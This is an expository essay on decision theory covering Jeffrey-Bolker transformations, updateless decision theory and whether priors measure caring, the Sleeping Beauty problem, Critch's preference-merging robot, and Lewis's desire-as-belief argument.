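The constant c allows the probabilities to change, but only as long as cV + d stays positive. A negative c would give some proposition a negative probability if desirability has no upper limit, and a positive c would do the same if it has no lower limit. For an agent whose desirabilities have neither limit, c must therefore be 0. Then d = 1, P′ equals P, and V can change only in its unit and zero point, as in the standard theory.

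A desirability scale that is unbounded in only one direction is not evidence that the agent wants anything to an extreme degree. If the scale starts at 0 and rises without limit, replacing V with V/(1 + V) and adjusting P to match gives a scale that never reaches 1 but describes the same preferences.

Savage's theory can't allow unlimited utilities because of the St Petersburg game. The game pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so each possible prize contributes 1 to the expected utility and the total is infinite. If utilities are unlimited, Savage's agent can always build such a gamble by attaching ever better prizes to ever less likely states. Jeffrey's agent can't attach prizes to states as it likes, so it can have unlimited desirabilities as long as the extreme propositions are improbable enough. For instance, if each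 proposition worth 2ⁿ has probability 1/4ⁿ, it contributes only 1/2ⁿ, and the total is finite.

That is still a demanding condition. If the agent gives any positive probability to somebody running the game with prizes worth those amounts to it, then "the game takes place" has infinite desirability. So does "the game takes place or it rains", which violates Averaging. The agent's beliefs are therefore unique only if its values are unbounded above and below and it is certain that nobody will ever offer it a gamble like this. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for preferences to be unbounded in both directions, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque" and adds that nobody has given an intuitive one.

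### Preferences as arrows

There is a simple picture of all this. Define Q(A) = P(A)V(A), the product of a proposition's probability and its desirability, and draw each proposition as an arrow that goes P(A) to the right and Q(A) up or down. The slope of the arrow is V(A), so the agent prefers steeper arrows. If two propositions can't both be true, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B", since both P and Q simply add. In these terms, the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation is

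P′ = cQ + dP

Q′ = aQ + bP

which rotates, stretches or slants the whole picture. The order of the slopes survives as long as every arrow still points to the right and the picture isn't reflected.

Vladimir Nesov, whose two probability functions came up earlier, had described P and Q in this way in 2009. He rescaled the utilities so that Q was also a probability function, then mixed the pair by setting P′ = αP + (1 − β)Q and Q′ = βQ + (1 − α)P. He mistakenly gave α > β as the condition for keeping the preferences. The correct condition is that αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β) is positive. This expression equals α + β − 1, so α and β must add up to more than 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the preferences are reversed even though α > β. With α = β = 1, nothing changes, yet Nesov's condition fails.

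In 2018 Abram Demski, developing an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, drew the arrows and rotated them. In his example, a traveller must take a left or right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds is actual. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The traveller initially assigns each path a probability of one half, and the choice of path gives no evidence about which world is actual.

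Rotating every arrow by 30 degrees gives P′ = 0.866P − 0.5Q and Q′ = 0.5P + 0.866Q. Dividing both by 0.866 makes the new probabilities add up to 1 without changing the slopes.

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
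| Right path in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

The traveller still goes left, but the path is now evidence about the world. The probability of Left World is 0.106/0.428, or about 25%, given the left path, and about 69% given the right path. The rotated traveller expects to choose badly but compensates by valuing the city far more. The difference in desirability between the paths rises from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. (Demski gives 0.9 rather than 1.45, but 0.9 does not follow from his set-up.) Risk-neutral probabilities similarly give extra weight to bad outcomes, with the utilities changed to match.

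New evidence doesn't separate the two travellers, because learning a proposition only removes arrows from the picture. But editing a value can lead them to choose different paths. If somebody adds 1.5 to the village's desirability in each description, the original traveller's V(right) rises to 0.5 and it switches paths. The rotated traveller gives the village only a 31% chance on the right path, so its V′(right) rises to about 0.75 and it still goes left.

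### How much does the rotation show?

Demski concluded that probability and utility are hard to separate, and that axioms like Savage's are "cheating" when they rule out the rotation. He thinks Jeffrey's theory is closer to how people reason, because it is fairly easy to compare two events and almost impossible to compare two complete descriptions of the world. He holds that an agent can have an expected value for everything without having an underlying utility function.

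The probability P constrains what the agent prefers, as a probability should. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but prefers "b or c" to "a or c". No choice of utilities can make this agent regard a, b and c as equally likely, because equal probabilities would force the opposite preference. A sceptic might object that P is a probability in name only, since any ranking can be given numbers, any number can be written as a ratio, and nothing obliges us to call the denominator a probability. But the result requires a ratio of two additive quantities, and most rankings can't be written that way because Averaging and Impartiality exclude them.

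Another reply is that the picture treats P and Q differently, since arrows can point down but never left. Probability is then the direction in which every arrow points at least partly. Demski answered that there is usually more than one such direction. Bolker's later account of his own proof, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, agrees with this. He considers all the mixtures of P and Q that are never negative. If they all lie along one line, P is unique. Otherwise they fill a wedge, and any direction strictly inside it would serve equally well as the agent's beliefs.

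The rotation also depends on Jeffrey's rule for valuing acts. Joyce (1999) compares formulas like Savage's with formulas like Jeffrey's. Suppose one path is worth 0.5 in both worlds, and a riskier path is worth 1 in Left World and −0.1 in Right World. At even odds the steady path is better, by 0.5 to 0.45. Now apply a transformation with c = −0.9 and d = 1, before rescaling the probabilities. By Jeffrey's rule the steady path is still better, by 0.91 to 0.76. But someone who uses the new numbers and assumes that the choice of path can't affect which world is actual will apply the same 28% chance of Left World to both paths. The risky path is then worth 2.77, so it becomes the better choice. Anyone who evaluates acts by their effects can keep the original choice only by supposing that the choice of path affects which world is actual.

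### Adding beliefs back in

The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the laws of probability from requirements of consistent reasoning before bringing in any preferences. On this approach, it is unsurprising and harmless that preferences alone don't fully determine P. Joyce proposed something similar within Jeffrey's theory, adding a ranking of propositions by how likely the agent considers them. This ranking has its own axioms and must agree with the agent's preferences. Together, the likelihood and preference rankings determine a unique P even when desirabilities are bounded.

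Only one number is undetermined, so a single suitable judgement can fix it. If Eve thinks acceptance exactly as likely as rejection, only the first of her two descriptions fits. If the traveller thinks the choice of path is no evidence about the world, nobody can rotate the arrows by 30 degrees. The drawback is that belief becomes a separate source of evidence, as Baccelli recommended for bets. Using such judgements also seems to answer Demski's charge of cheating, because most people do have opinions about whether taking a path is evidence of what lies at the end of it.

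Samet and Schmeidler do without a separate ranking of likelihoods by letting the agent's act vary. They keep Savage's distinction between acts and outcomes but ask how desirable events are given an act. With one act, the agent's beliefs are only as determinate as Eve's. They therefore consider a large family of acts and require the agent's judgements to agree across it. The same events must be impossible under every act. If two acts have the same results in each of two events, those events must rank the same way under both acts. Likelihood comparisons must also not change from one act to another. Under these conditions exactly one P fits, and U is fixed except for its unit and zero point.

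Eve's case shows why this works. Suppose a rival journal would accept her paper in the states where the first would reject it, reject it where the first would accept it, and ask for a revision in the same states as the first. With equal probabilities, she should still be indifferent between a revision and "accepted or rejected". On the optimistic description, however, the rival accepts with probability 1/6 and rejects with probability 1/2, so "accepted or rejected" is worth only 0.25 and a revision is worth 0.75. Asking Eve which she prefers from the rival journal would therefore reveal which description is hers.

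The weak point of Samet and Schmeidler's theory is its assumption that an outcome is worth the same however it comes about. One advantage of this assumption over Savage's version is that it can be tested against what people report. Mr Smith's bets never revealed that money was worth less to him if his wife died. But he can say whether "I win $10 and she has died" is worse news than "I win $10", and if it is, winning $10 doesn't count as an outcome in Samet and Schmeidler's sense. Describing outcomes in more detail brings back the impossible acts that troubled Savage. Samet and Schmeidler also rely on what people say about their hopes, or on measurements such as brain signals, so their theory is no longer about choice alone.

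### Merging two agents

Demski thought the arrows might help combine the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences are consistent and respect its members' unanimous preferences, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His proof assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. When they disagree, one can't simply average their beliefs and utilities separately. Demski suggested averaging the arrows instead, though he said he had not worked out the details.

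*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot uses the average of their beliefs and the average of their utilities, it assigns each colour a probability of 0.5, a value of 15 to giving one person the whole cake, and a value of 20 to sharing it. The robot therefore always shares, and Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 20. They would both prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

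A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other. Critch proved that a robot's plan meets this standard only if the robot judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and multiplies the weight on each person's utility by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. A later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), keeps this result and also recovers Harsanyi's fixed weights when the people share their beliefs.

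Averaging the arrows gives the same answer here. Each person's Q already multiplies their utilities by their own probabilities, so after a red observation Alice's Q counts nine times as heavily as Bob's, and the three options again score 27, 20 and 3. This works only because Alice and Bob agree on how likely the robot is to choose each option once it has seen the colour. They agree because Critch assumes that they both know its plan.

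If Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the robot is to take each act, merging them by Demski's method can produce an agent that chooses a plan neither of them wants. Suppose Alice values plans X and Y at 10 and 9, and Bob values them at 5 and 4, so both prefer X. Alice thinks the robot will choose X with probability 0.1 and Bob thinks 0.9; otherwise it will choose Y. Averaging their arrows with equal weights gives X a desirability of (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 5.5 and Y a desirability of (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 8.5, so the merged agent picks Y. A single agent can give its own acts any probabilities without affecting its choice, but the merged agent's choice can depend on the probabilities Alice and Bob give the robot's acts. They also can't choose their descriptions separately, because transforming only Alice's arrows changes her probabilities for those acts and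 leaves Bob's the same.

Broome's results suggest that no general method will do better if the group must rank every proposition and respect unanimity about all of them. He shows that, in Jeffrey's theory, the members of such a group must agree on probabilities if their desirabilities are unbounded in both directions and sufficiently independent of one another. Critch's requirement is weaker because his robot has to satisfy Alice and Bob only about its overall plan.

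Critch's robot behaves as though a hidden coin toss had settled both how the world works and whose utility is right to pursue. Seeing red is evidence that the coin favoured Alice, so a single weight represents both how much the robot trusts her predictions and how much it serves her interests. Critch calls the coin a fiction because Alice and Bob each update their beliefs but not their values. He suggests that a person implicitly compromising between several outlooks might experience such a shift in weight as finding the answer to a moral question.

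## Can a probability be a measure of how much an agent cares?

Critch's robot changes the weights it gives to Alice and Bob as evidence comes in, whereas an agent using updateless decision theory never changes the weights it gives to possible worlds. These weights are its prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. The agent uses its prior to score each policy, a rule for what to do after every possible observation. It chooses the policy with the highest score in advance and then follows it, so its observations determine only which part of the policy applies.

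The theory was a response to cases like counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the agent has $100 and the coin lands heads. If the agent updates in the usual way, it is now sure of heads, so it sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050, and refusing was worth 100.

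Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence of, as Jeffrey's theory did with the twin. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, agents of both kinds refuse to pay when Omega asks, though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing. The updateless agent pays because paying was part of the best policy.

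McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f,E) U(E)

where E runs over the ways history might go and M(f,E) is the weight on history E if the agent follows f. The agent works out this sum once, before any input arrives, and from then on only has to look up what the best policy prescribes. The prior therefore has one job, which is to multiply utilities. Doubling the weight on the tails world has the same effect on the choice as doubling everything at stake there.

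As the example of the two walkers showed, an ordinary agent's choices also depend only on such products. But evidence changes an ordinary agent's P and not its U, which was one of Wei Dai's reasons for keeping the two separate. In an updateless agent, evidence changes neither. The agent that pays Omega has seen the coin land heads and doesn't doubt it, but still gives the tails world a weight of 0.5. It seems more natural to regard this 0.5 as a caring measure than as a belief about the coin. On this reading, the agent cares as much about what happens in the tails world as in the one it is in.

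### The prior as part of preference

The idea was already present when Wei Dai first set out the theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He pictured the agent as a piece of code and each possible world as a program that runs this code at some point. The agent doesn't know which program its world is, so it has preferences about how a whole list of programs should run. If what it wants in each program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, one can write its preferences as

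U(E₁, E₂, …) = p₁u₁(E₁) + p₂u₂(E₂) + …

where Eᵢ is what happens when program i runs. The weights p₁, p₂ and so on look like a prior, but here they are part of the agent's utility function.

Nesov, whose two probability functions could stand in for P and U, likewise holds that the prior is part of preference and no more objective than utility. He adds that the agent still isn't free to pick its prior, because choosing one is a decision it can judge only by the preferences it already has. He also limits the claim to agents whose way of deciding is already settled. For somebody who has only a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, he thinks probability would be much more separate from preference.

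Some probabilities in Wei Dai's theory still express uncertainty rather than how much the agent cares. To decide whether to pay Omega, the agent has to estimate how accurate Omega's predictions are, and it may not have the computing power to work this out exactly. Wei Dai gave the agent a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible answers. Since a given program can run in only one way, these probabilities express ignorance of a fact. He called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder, because nobody had solved the problem of uncertainty about mathematics.

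Later that year, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai listed four things that weights on possible worlds might mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

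All four troubled him because the prior seems arbitrary. It is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. One popular proposal treats the world as the output of a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and total ignorance gives no reason to choose one language over another. David Matolcsi points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing next door" would be a very short program in some convoluted language.

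Wei Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because we are allowed to have arbitrary values. He conceded that this might only add one more hard problem to those already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, the agent in the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't know which world she is in. Researchers toss a fair coin, then put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. If the coin landed heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it landed tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers have argued for years about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

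Halfers answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing. Thirders answer 1/3, because only one of the three awakenings she can't tell apart follows heads. Frequencies are consistent with both answers. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so the coin lands heads in half of the runs, but only a third of the awakenings follow heads. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that calibration is ambiguous in the same way, since being right half the time can mean at half the awakenings or in half the runs.

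Armstrong asks instead what Beauty should do. At each awakening, somebody offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she can buy it for £x. Since she can't tell the awakenings apart, she will make the same choice at each. If she adds up the gains from every awakening, the policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she averages the gains over the awakenings in each run, it is worth

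½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than 1/2. Both calculations use only the coin's ordinary odds. The prices differ because two gains count for twice as much as one in the first calculation and not in the second, which is a matter of value.

These calculations are part of what Armstrong calls anthropic decision theory, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world. He describes it as updateless decision theory for such problems. His general version also lets non-identical agents coordinate, provided that their decisions would be linked if they believed they were.

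An onlooker who sees Beauty buy the coupon for 60p can infer that she is a thirder only with a further assumption about whether she takes responsibility for that purchase alone or for every purchase linked to it.

| Credence in heads | What she counts | Value of buying | Most she will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | This purchase alone | ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | All linked purchases | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | 2/3 |
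| 1/2 | This purchase alone | ½(1 − x) − ½x | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | All linked purchases | ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x | 4/5 |

The first two Beauties have different credences but will pay the same price. A causal decision theorist counts only her own purchase and an evidential one counts all of them, so Armstrong concludes that an observer can't work out these Beauties' credences or decision theories from what they do. The Beauty in the last row counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her responsibility. If she buys at 75p, she loses 12.5p per run on average.

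Credence matters once an agent's decision theory and values are fixed. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers problems in which the payoffs add up over awakenings. If Beauty follows causal decision theory, she always maximises her expected total as a thirder, but sometimes fails to as a halfer. In the coupon case, a causal halfer refuses to pay 60p and misses an expected gain of 10p per run. So Beauty can do without the credence of 1/3 only if she evaluates the whole policy or otherwise counts the purchases she isn't making now. The result assumes that success is measured by the total, which a Beauty who cares about the average wouldn't accept.

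Matolcsi replaces the money with chocolate. At each awakening, Beauty chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece if a fresh random draw succeeds, with probability p. The value of p at which she doesn't mind which she gets is supposed to be her probability of heads. If two identical pieces, both forgotten, are exactly twice as good as one, then 1.5p = ½ and p is 1/3. If they are only as good as one, she wants the best chance of at least one piece, so

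½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½

and p is about 0.382. Matolcsi's own view is that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, which puts his answer between the two. He concludes that we shouldn't ask for a probability here at all, only which bet Beauty is taking.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Armstrong imagines an agent that cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. It can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives some danger and a coupon that pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. Suppose that probability is 1/2, and there will have been 1,000 billion people in total if humanity survives and 100 billion if it doesn't. A pound raises the average ten times as much in the smaller population, so the second coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to this agent as the first. An observer might think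 that the agent expects humanity to die out, even though it gives survival and the unrelated event the same probability.

### Can a caring agent learn?

The obvious objection to treating priors as a measure of how much an agent cares is that beliefs should depend on evidence. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* pointed out that their coins had always come up heads about half the time, and asked whether such regularities still mean anything if probabilities only measure caring.

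Wei Dai had already dealt with part of this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The agent gives equal weight to every order in which the balls could come out and never revises these weights. What it announces after a first red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. The best policy is therefore to announce 4/9, as an agent that updates its beliefs would. The same holds at every later draw, so the agent's predictions follow the evidence although its weights never change.

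The predictions are only as good as the weights, however. Suppose another agent cares nine times as much about the orders that begin with red as about the rest. It will announce a probability of 0.9 that the first ball is red. If we count all the orders equally, its average score on that ball (using logarithms to base 2) is about −1.74, while announcing 0.5 would have scored −1, so the agent looks badly calibrated to us. But by its own weights, 0.9 scores about −0.47 and 0.5 still scores −1, so it has no reason to change. An agent that believed red was 90% likely would make the same announcement and defend it with the same arithmetic. The caring reading therefore doesn't create this problem, but it does make it harder to call the agent mistaken.

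Another commenter asked about an altruist who still cares about the heads worlds after learning that the coin landed tails. This altruist surely gives a probability close to 1 to tails in their own world, so what does that probability measure? A reply in the thread said that a probability reflects both how much one cares about a world and how much one thinks one can influence it. A clearer answer, suggested by the urn, is that the probability is the share of tails worlds, by weight, among the worlds in which the altruist sees what they have just seen. This share responds to evidence as a belief should, even if the weights express caring.

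### Caring only about convenient worlds

If the measure is a matter of values, an agent could apparently ignore any world it chooses. One commenter asked why anyone should care about worlds where horrible things happen instead of caring only about worlds where everything works out. The commenter added that, on this view, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste.

Policies limit the damage somewhat. A walker who cares a million times less about rainy worlds than about dry ones will leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast. But once it is raining, the decision to take shelter affects only rainy worlds, so the walker takes shelter despite their tiny weight. If that weight were exactly zero, every reaction to rain would score the same and the theory would give no guidance.

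If a probability measures how much an agent cares, it measures how much the agent cares about a possible world. A wish to survive belongs in the utilities, where dying has a low value. A critic in the thread objected that someone who cares about living until tomorrow doesn't give death a probability of zero, because that would make them indifferent to stepping in front of a bus. That is true, but the indifference would come from giving no weight to the worlds in which the bus hits them.

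The main reply was that nobody can adopt a wishful measure just because it would be pleasant, any more than they can make themselves happy by assigning infinite utility to everything. Suppose someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets and care only about the worlds where you win, you may already care more about simple, lawful worlds. The commenter answered that wishing had never worked when he tried it. But Matolcsi observes that every sunrise so far fits the hypothesis that the sun will stop rising on a particular future date just as well as the hypothesis that it will keep rising. Only a prior can count against the first hypothesis, whether we call that prior a belief or a caring measure.

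This explains why most people don't have a wishful measure, but it doesn't show that someone who has one is making an error. Matolcsi finds that hard to accept. If a friend gave a 50% chance that Bigfoot was in the next room, Matolcsi wouldn't treat it like a preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream. Defenders of the caring reading can answer that beliefs have the same problem, because the laws of probability also allow the friend's prior. On the caring reading, the dispute is about values. Wei Dai thinks moral philosophy has arguments about what to value, though they are generally much weaker.

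Whether we read a probability as a belief or as a degree of caring also affects how two people can handle a disagreement. Critch's plan for dividing the cake suits Alice and Bob equally well whether Alice expects the cake to look red or just cares more about the worlds where it does. But if they disagree about what to expect, they might come to agree by comparing evidence, whereas if they differ only in which worlds they care about, they have no evidence to compare and can only bargain.

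### Branches of the quantum world

Physicists and philosophers have had a similar debate about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch, and the theory gives each branch a weight that nobody gets to choose. Somebody who knows all this has no reason to wonder which result will happen. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, argues that such a person doesn't need uncertainty, only a principle of rationality that requires her to care about what happens on each branch in proportion to its weight. David Deutsch and David Wallace had tried to derive such a principle from the axioms of decision theory.

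Critics ask why an agent shouldn't count every branch equally, and how observed frequencies could support a theory on which every sequence of results occurs somewhere. Suppose there are ten measurements, each with one result of weight 0.9 and another of weight 0.1. If each measurement makes exactly two branches, there are 1,024 after all ten. Only 11 of them contain the heavier result nine or ten times, but those 11 have 74% of the total weight. An observer who goes by weight will consider such a run typical and take it to support the theory, while one who counts branches will consider it very unusual. The philosopher David Papineau suggested in 1996 that believers in many worlds could simply stipulate that the weights should guide decisions. He argued that conventional thought has no good justification for letting ordinary probabilities guide decisions either.

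If Deutsch and Wallace are right, a rational agent can't simply choose how much to care about each branch. That would answer the charge of arbitrariness only for worlds that obey quantum mechanics. One of Wei Dai's commenters used a similar argument to argue that not every weight is a matter of taste, but admitted never having seen anyone try to explain how much weight quantum worlds should get relative to worlds with different physics.

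## Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

A caring measure is a probability reinterpreted as a kind of value. Philosophers have also tried the reverse, treating a desire as a kind of belief. On one old view, to want tea is to believe that tea is good. If that view were right, a rational agent would want whatever it believed to be good, and it would need no separate set of values.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a case that seems to support the idea that a desire can be a belief about what is good. A philosophy department must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and co-operative. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane against all your inclinations, because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved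 you without any desire. Lewis, who sides with Hume, replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. You feel enthusiasm about working with Neiss and none about hiring the best candidate, but you want both, and a cold desire can move you too.

An opponent of Hume can agree that you have the cold desire but claim that it is just your belief about what would be good. Lewis set out to refute this claim.

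### The thesis and the proof

For each proposition A, let A* be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that

V(A) = P(A*)

for every rational agent, whatever evidence it has. Here V is desirability in Jeffrey's sense, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If you are 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good, your desire that the department hire him should have strength 0.7. The thesis needn't concern objective goodness. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out, A* could equally mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, and Lewis's proof would apply just as well.

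Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, gives a simpler proof than the original paper. It has three steps:

1. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
2. The thesis must still hold after the agent learns A, when its probability for A* is P(A*|A). Since the desirability of A hasn't changed, P(A*|A) must equal P(A*). In other words, A and A* must be independent.
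3. The agent may later learn something that destroys this independence. If it learns "A or A*", it rules out only cases in which A is false. P(A*|A) therefore stays the same, while P(A*) goes up.

Suppose A is "the department hires Meane" and A* is "it would be good for the department to hire Meane." You think A and A* are independent, each with probability 1/2. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of them is true.

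| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and hiring him is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and hiring him is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and hiring him would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and hiring him would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A*) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| V(A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

V(A) stays at 1/2 because it is an average over the ways the department might hire Meane, and the remark doesn't change their relative probabilities. So you are now more confident that hiring him would be good, but you don't want it any more than before.

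The gap between P(A*) and V(A) can be much larger than this. If you started with a 1% probability for A and 10% for A*, the same remark would raise P(A*) to about 92% and leave V(A) at 10%. P(A*) can also fall below V(A). If you learned in the original case that either A is true or A* is false, P(A*) would fall to 1/3 and V(A) would still be 1/2. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, conclude that a looser thesis, that desire is only close or proportional to belief, also fails.

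The evidence needn't be conclusive either. Suppose you half trust your colleague, and the remark raises your probability for "A or A*" from 75% to 90%. Then P(A*) rises to 60%. Lewis's 1988 proof used uncertain evidence of this kind.

The proof requires an agent who is unsure about A and A* and thinks they might both be false. An agent who was already certain what was good could satisfy the thesis. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) reached a similar negative result, which also depends on Invariance.

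Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017) reports that most critics accept Lewis's proof but argue that it shows less than it seems to. Campbell thinks the proof is unsound because it needs an assumption that Lewis's own principles refute.

### How good A would be if it were true

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced the belief that A is good with a conditional belief:

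V(A) = P(A*|A)

This gives up the claim that a desire matches the agent's plain confidence that A is good. A and A* no longer have to be independent, and in the example both sides of the equation stay at 1/2 after the remark. The change is also reasonable in itself, because if your colleagues are good judges, their hiring Meane would be evidence that he was worth hiring. News that he has the job should then be more welcome than your present opinion of him suggests.

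The cost appears when we apply Price's equation to complete possible worlds. A complete world settles everything, including whether that world is good, so its desirability must be either 1 or 0. If we collect all the worlds that score 1 into a single proposition G, then Jeffrey's averaging rule gives

V(A) = P(G|A)

for every A. The many propositions about goodness have dropped out, leaving one proposition G that every rational agent wants to be true. Lewis called such a view "desire by necessity". His verdict in 1996 was that it does oppose Hume, but not in the way his opponents needed. He said little about why, but one can see a reason. His opponent wanted your belief about hiring Meane to produce a desire to hire him. On this view, you want to hire him because you already want G and think that hiring him makes G likelier, which is how Hume's followers explain desires too. They would object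 only to the claim that every rational agent must want the same G.

### Degrees of goodness

Lewis's thesis has another problem, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. But saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, and no probability can be close to 2. To keep your desire to save both below 1, you would have to be less than 50% sure that it would be good to save Ann. With six friends in the water, you could be no more confident that it would be good to save any given one than that a die will land on six.

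Saving both is "twice as desirable" as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a 50% chance of saving both, with both drowning otherwise. This assumes that it is certainly bad for both to drown. If your confidence that a rescue would be good were 90% for Ann alone and 95% for the pair, the thesis would make saving both only about 5% more desirable. One could deny that saving both is much better, but most people who had pulled Ann out of the water would still take a considerable risk to reach Bob.

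The difficulty is that A* allows only two possibilities, good and not good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allowed degrees instead. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = Σᵢ i × P(Gᵢ|A)

so a rational agent desires A to the extent of its expected goodness. You can now be certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 1 and that saving both would be good to degree 2.

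Broome thought that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this equation. They disagree about what makes a world good, which Humeans think depends ultimately on what people desire. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Jeffrey's theory implies the equation once we sort worlds by how desirable they are. This makes the equation hard to reject, but it also means that accepting it doesn't commit anyone to reducing desire to belief.

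The equation also does not make a desire a belief in any one proposition, since V(A) combines several conditional probabilities. Broome warned against reading P(Gᵢ|A) as the agent's probability for a further proposition, "A is good to degree i", because Lewis had shown in 1976, in his work on "if" statements, that no fixed proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability, except in trivial cases.

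### Letting "good" change its meaning

The proof assumes that A* is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption and let A* depend on the agent's probabilities and desirabilities, just as the meaning of "I am hungry" depends on who says it and when. After your colleague's remark, the old A* has probability 2/3, but "hiring Meane is good" may now express a different proposition for you, whose probability may be 1/2.

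However, there has to be a proposition with the right probability. If you could distinguish only the three remaining rows of the table, every proposition would have probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none could match a desire of strength 1/2. Hájek and Pettit mention that this could be a problem for people, whose beliefs may come in only a limited number of degrees.

For an agent with a full range of probabilities, the opposite worry arises. Lewis complained that the victory would be too easy, because we can always find some proposition with the right probability, and nothing would make us call it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories already make words like "good" vary in this way. For example:

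- On the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A.
- Some consequentialists say that the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own probabilities. "Right" then changes its application as those probabilities change, even if what counts as a good result doesn't.

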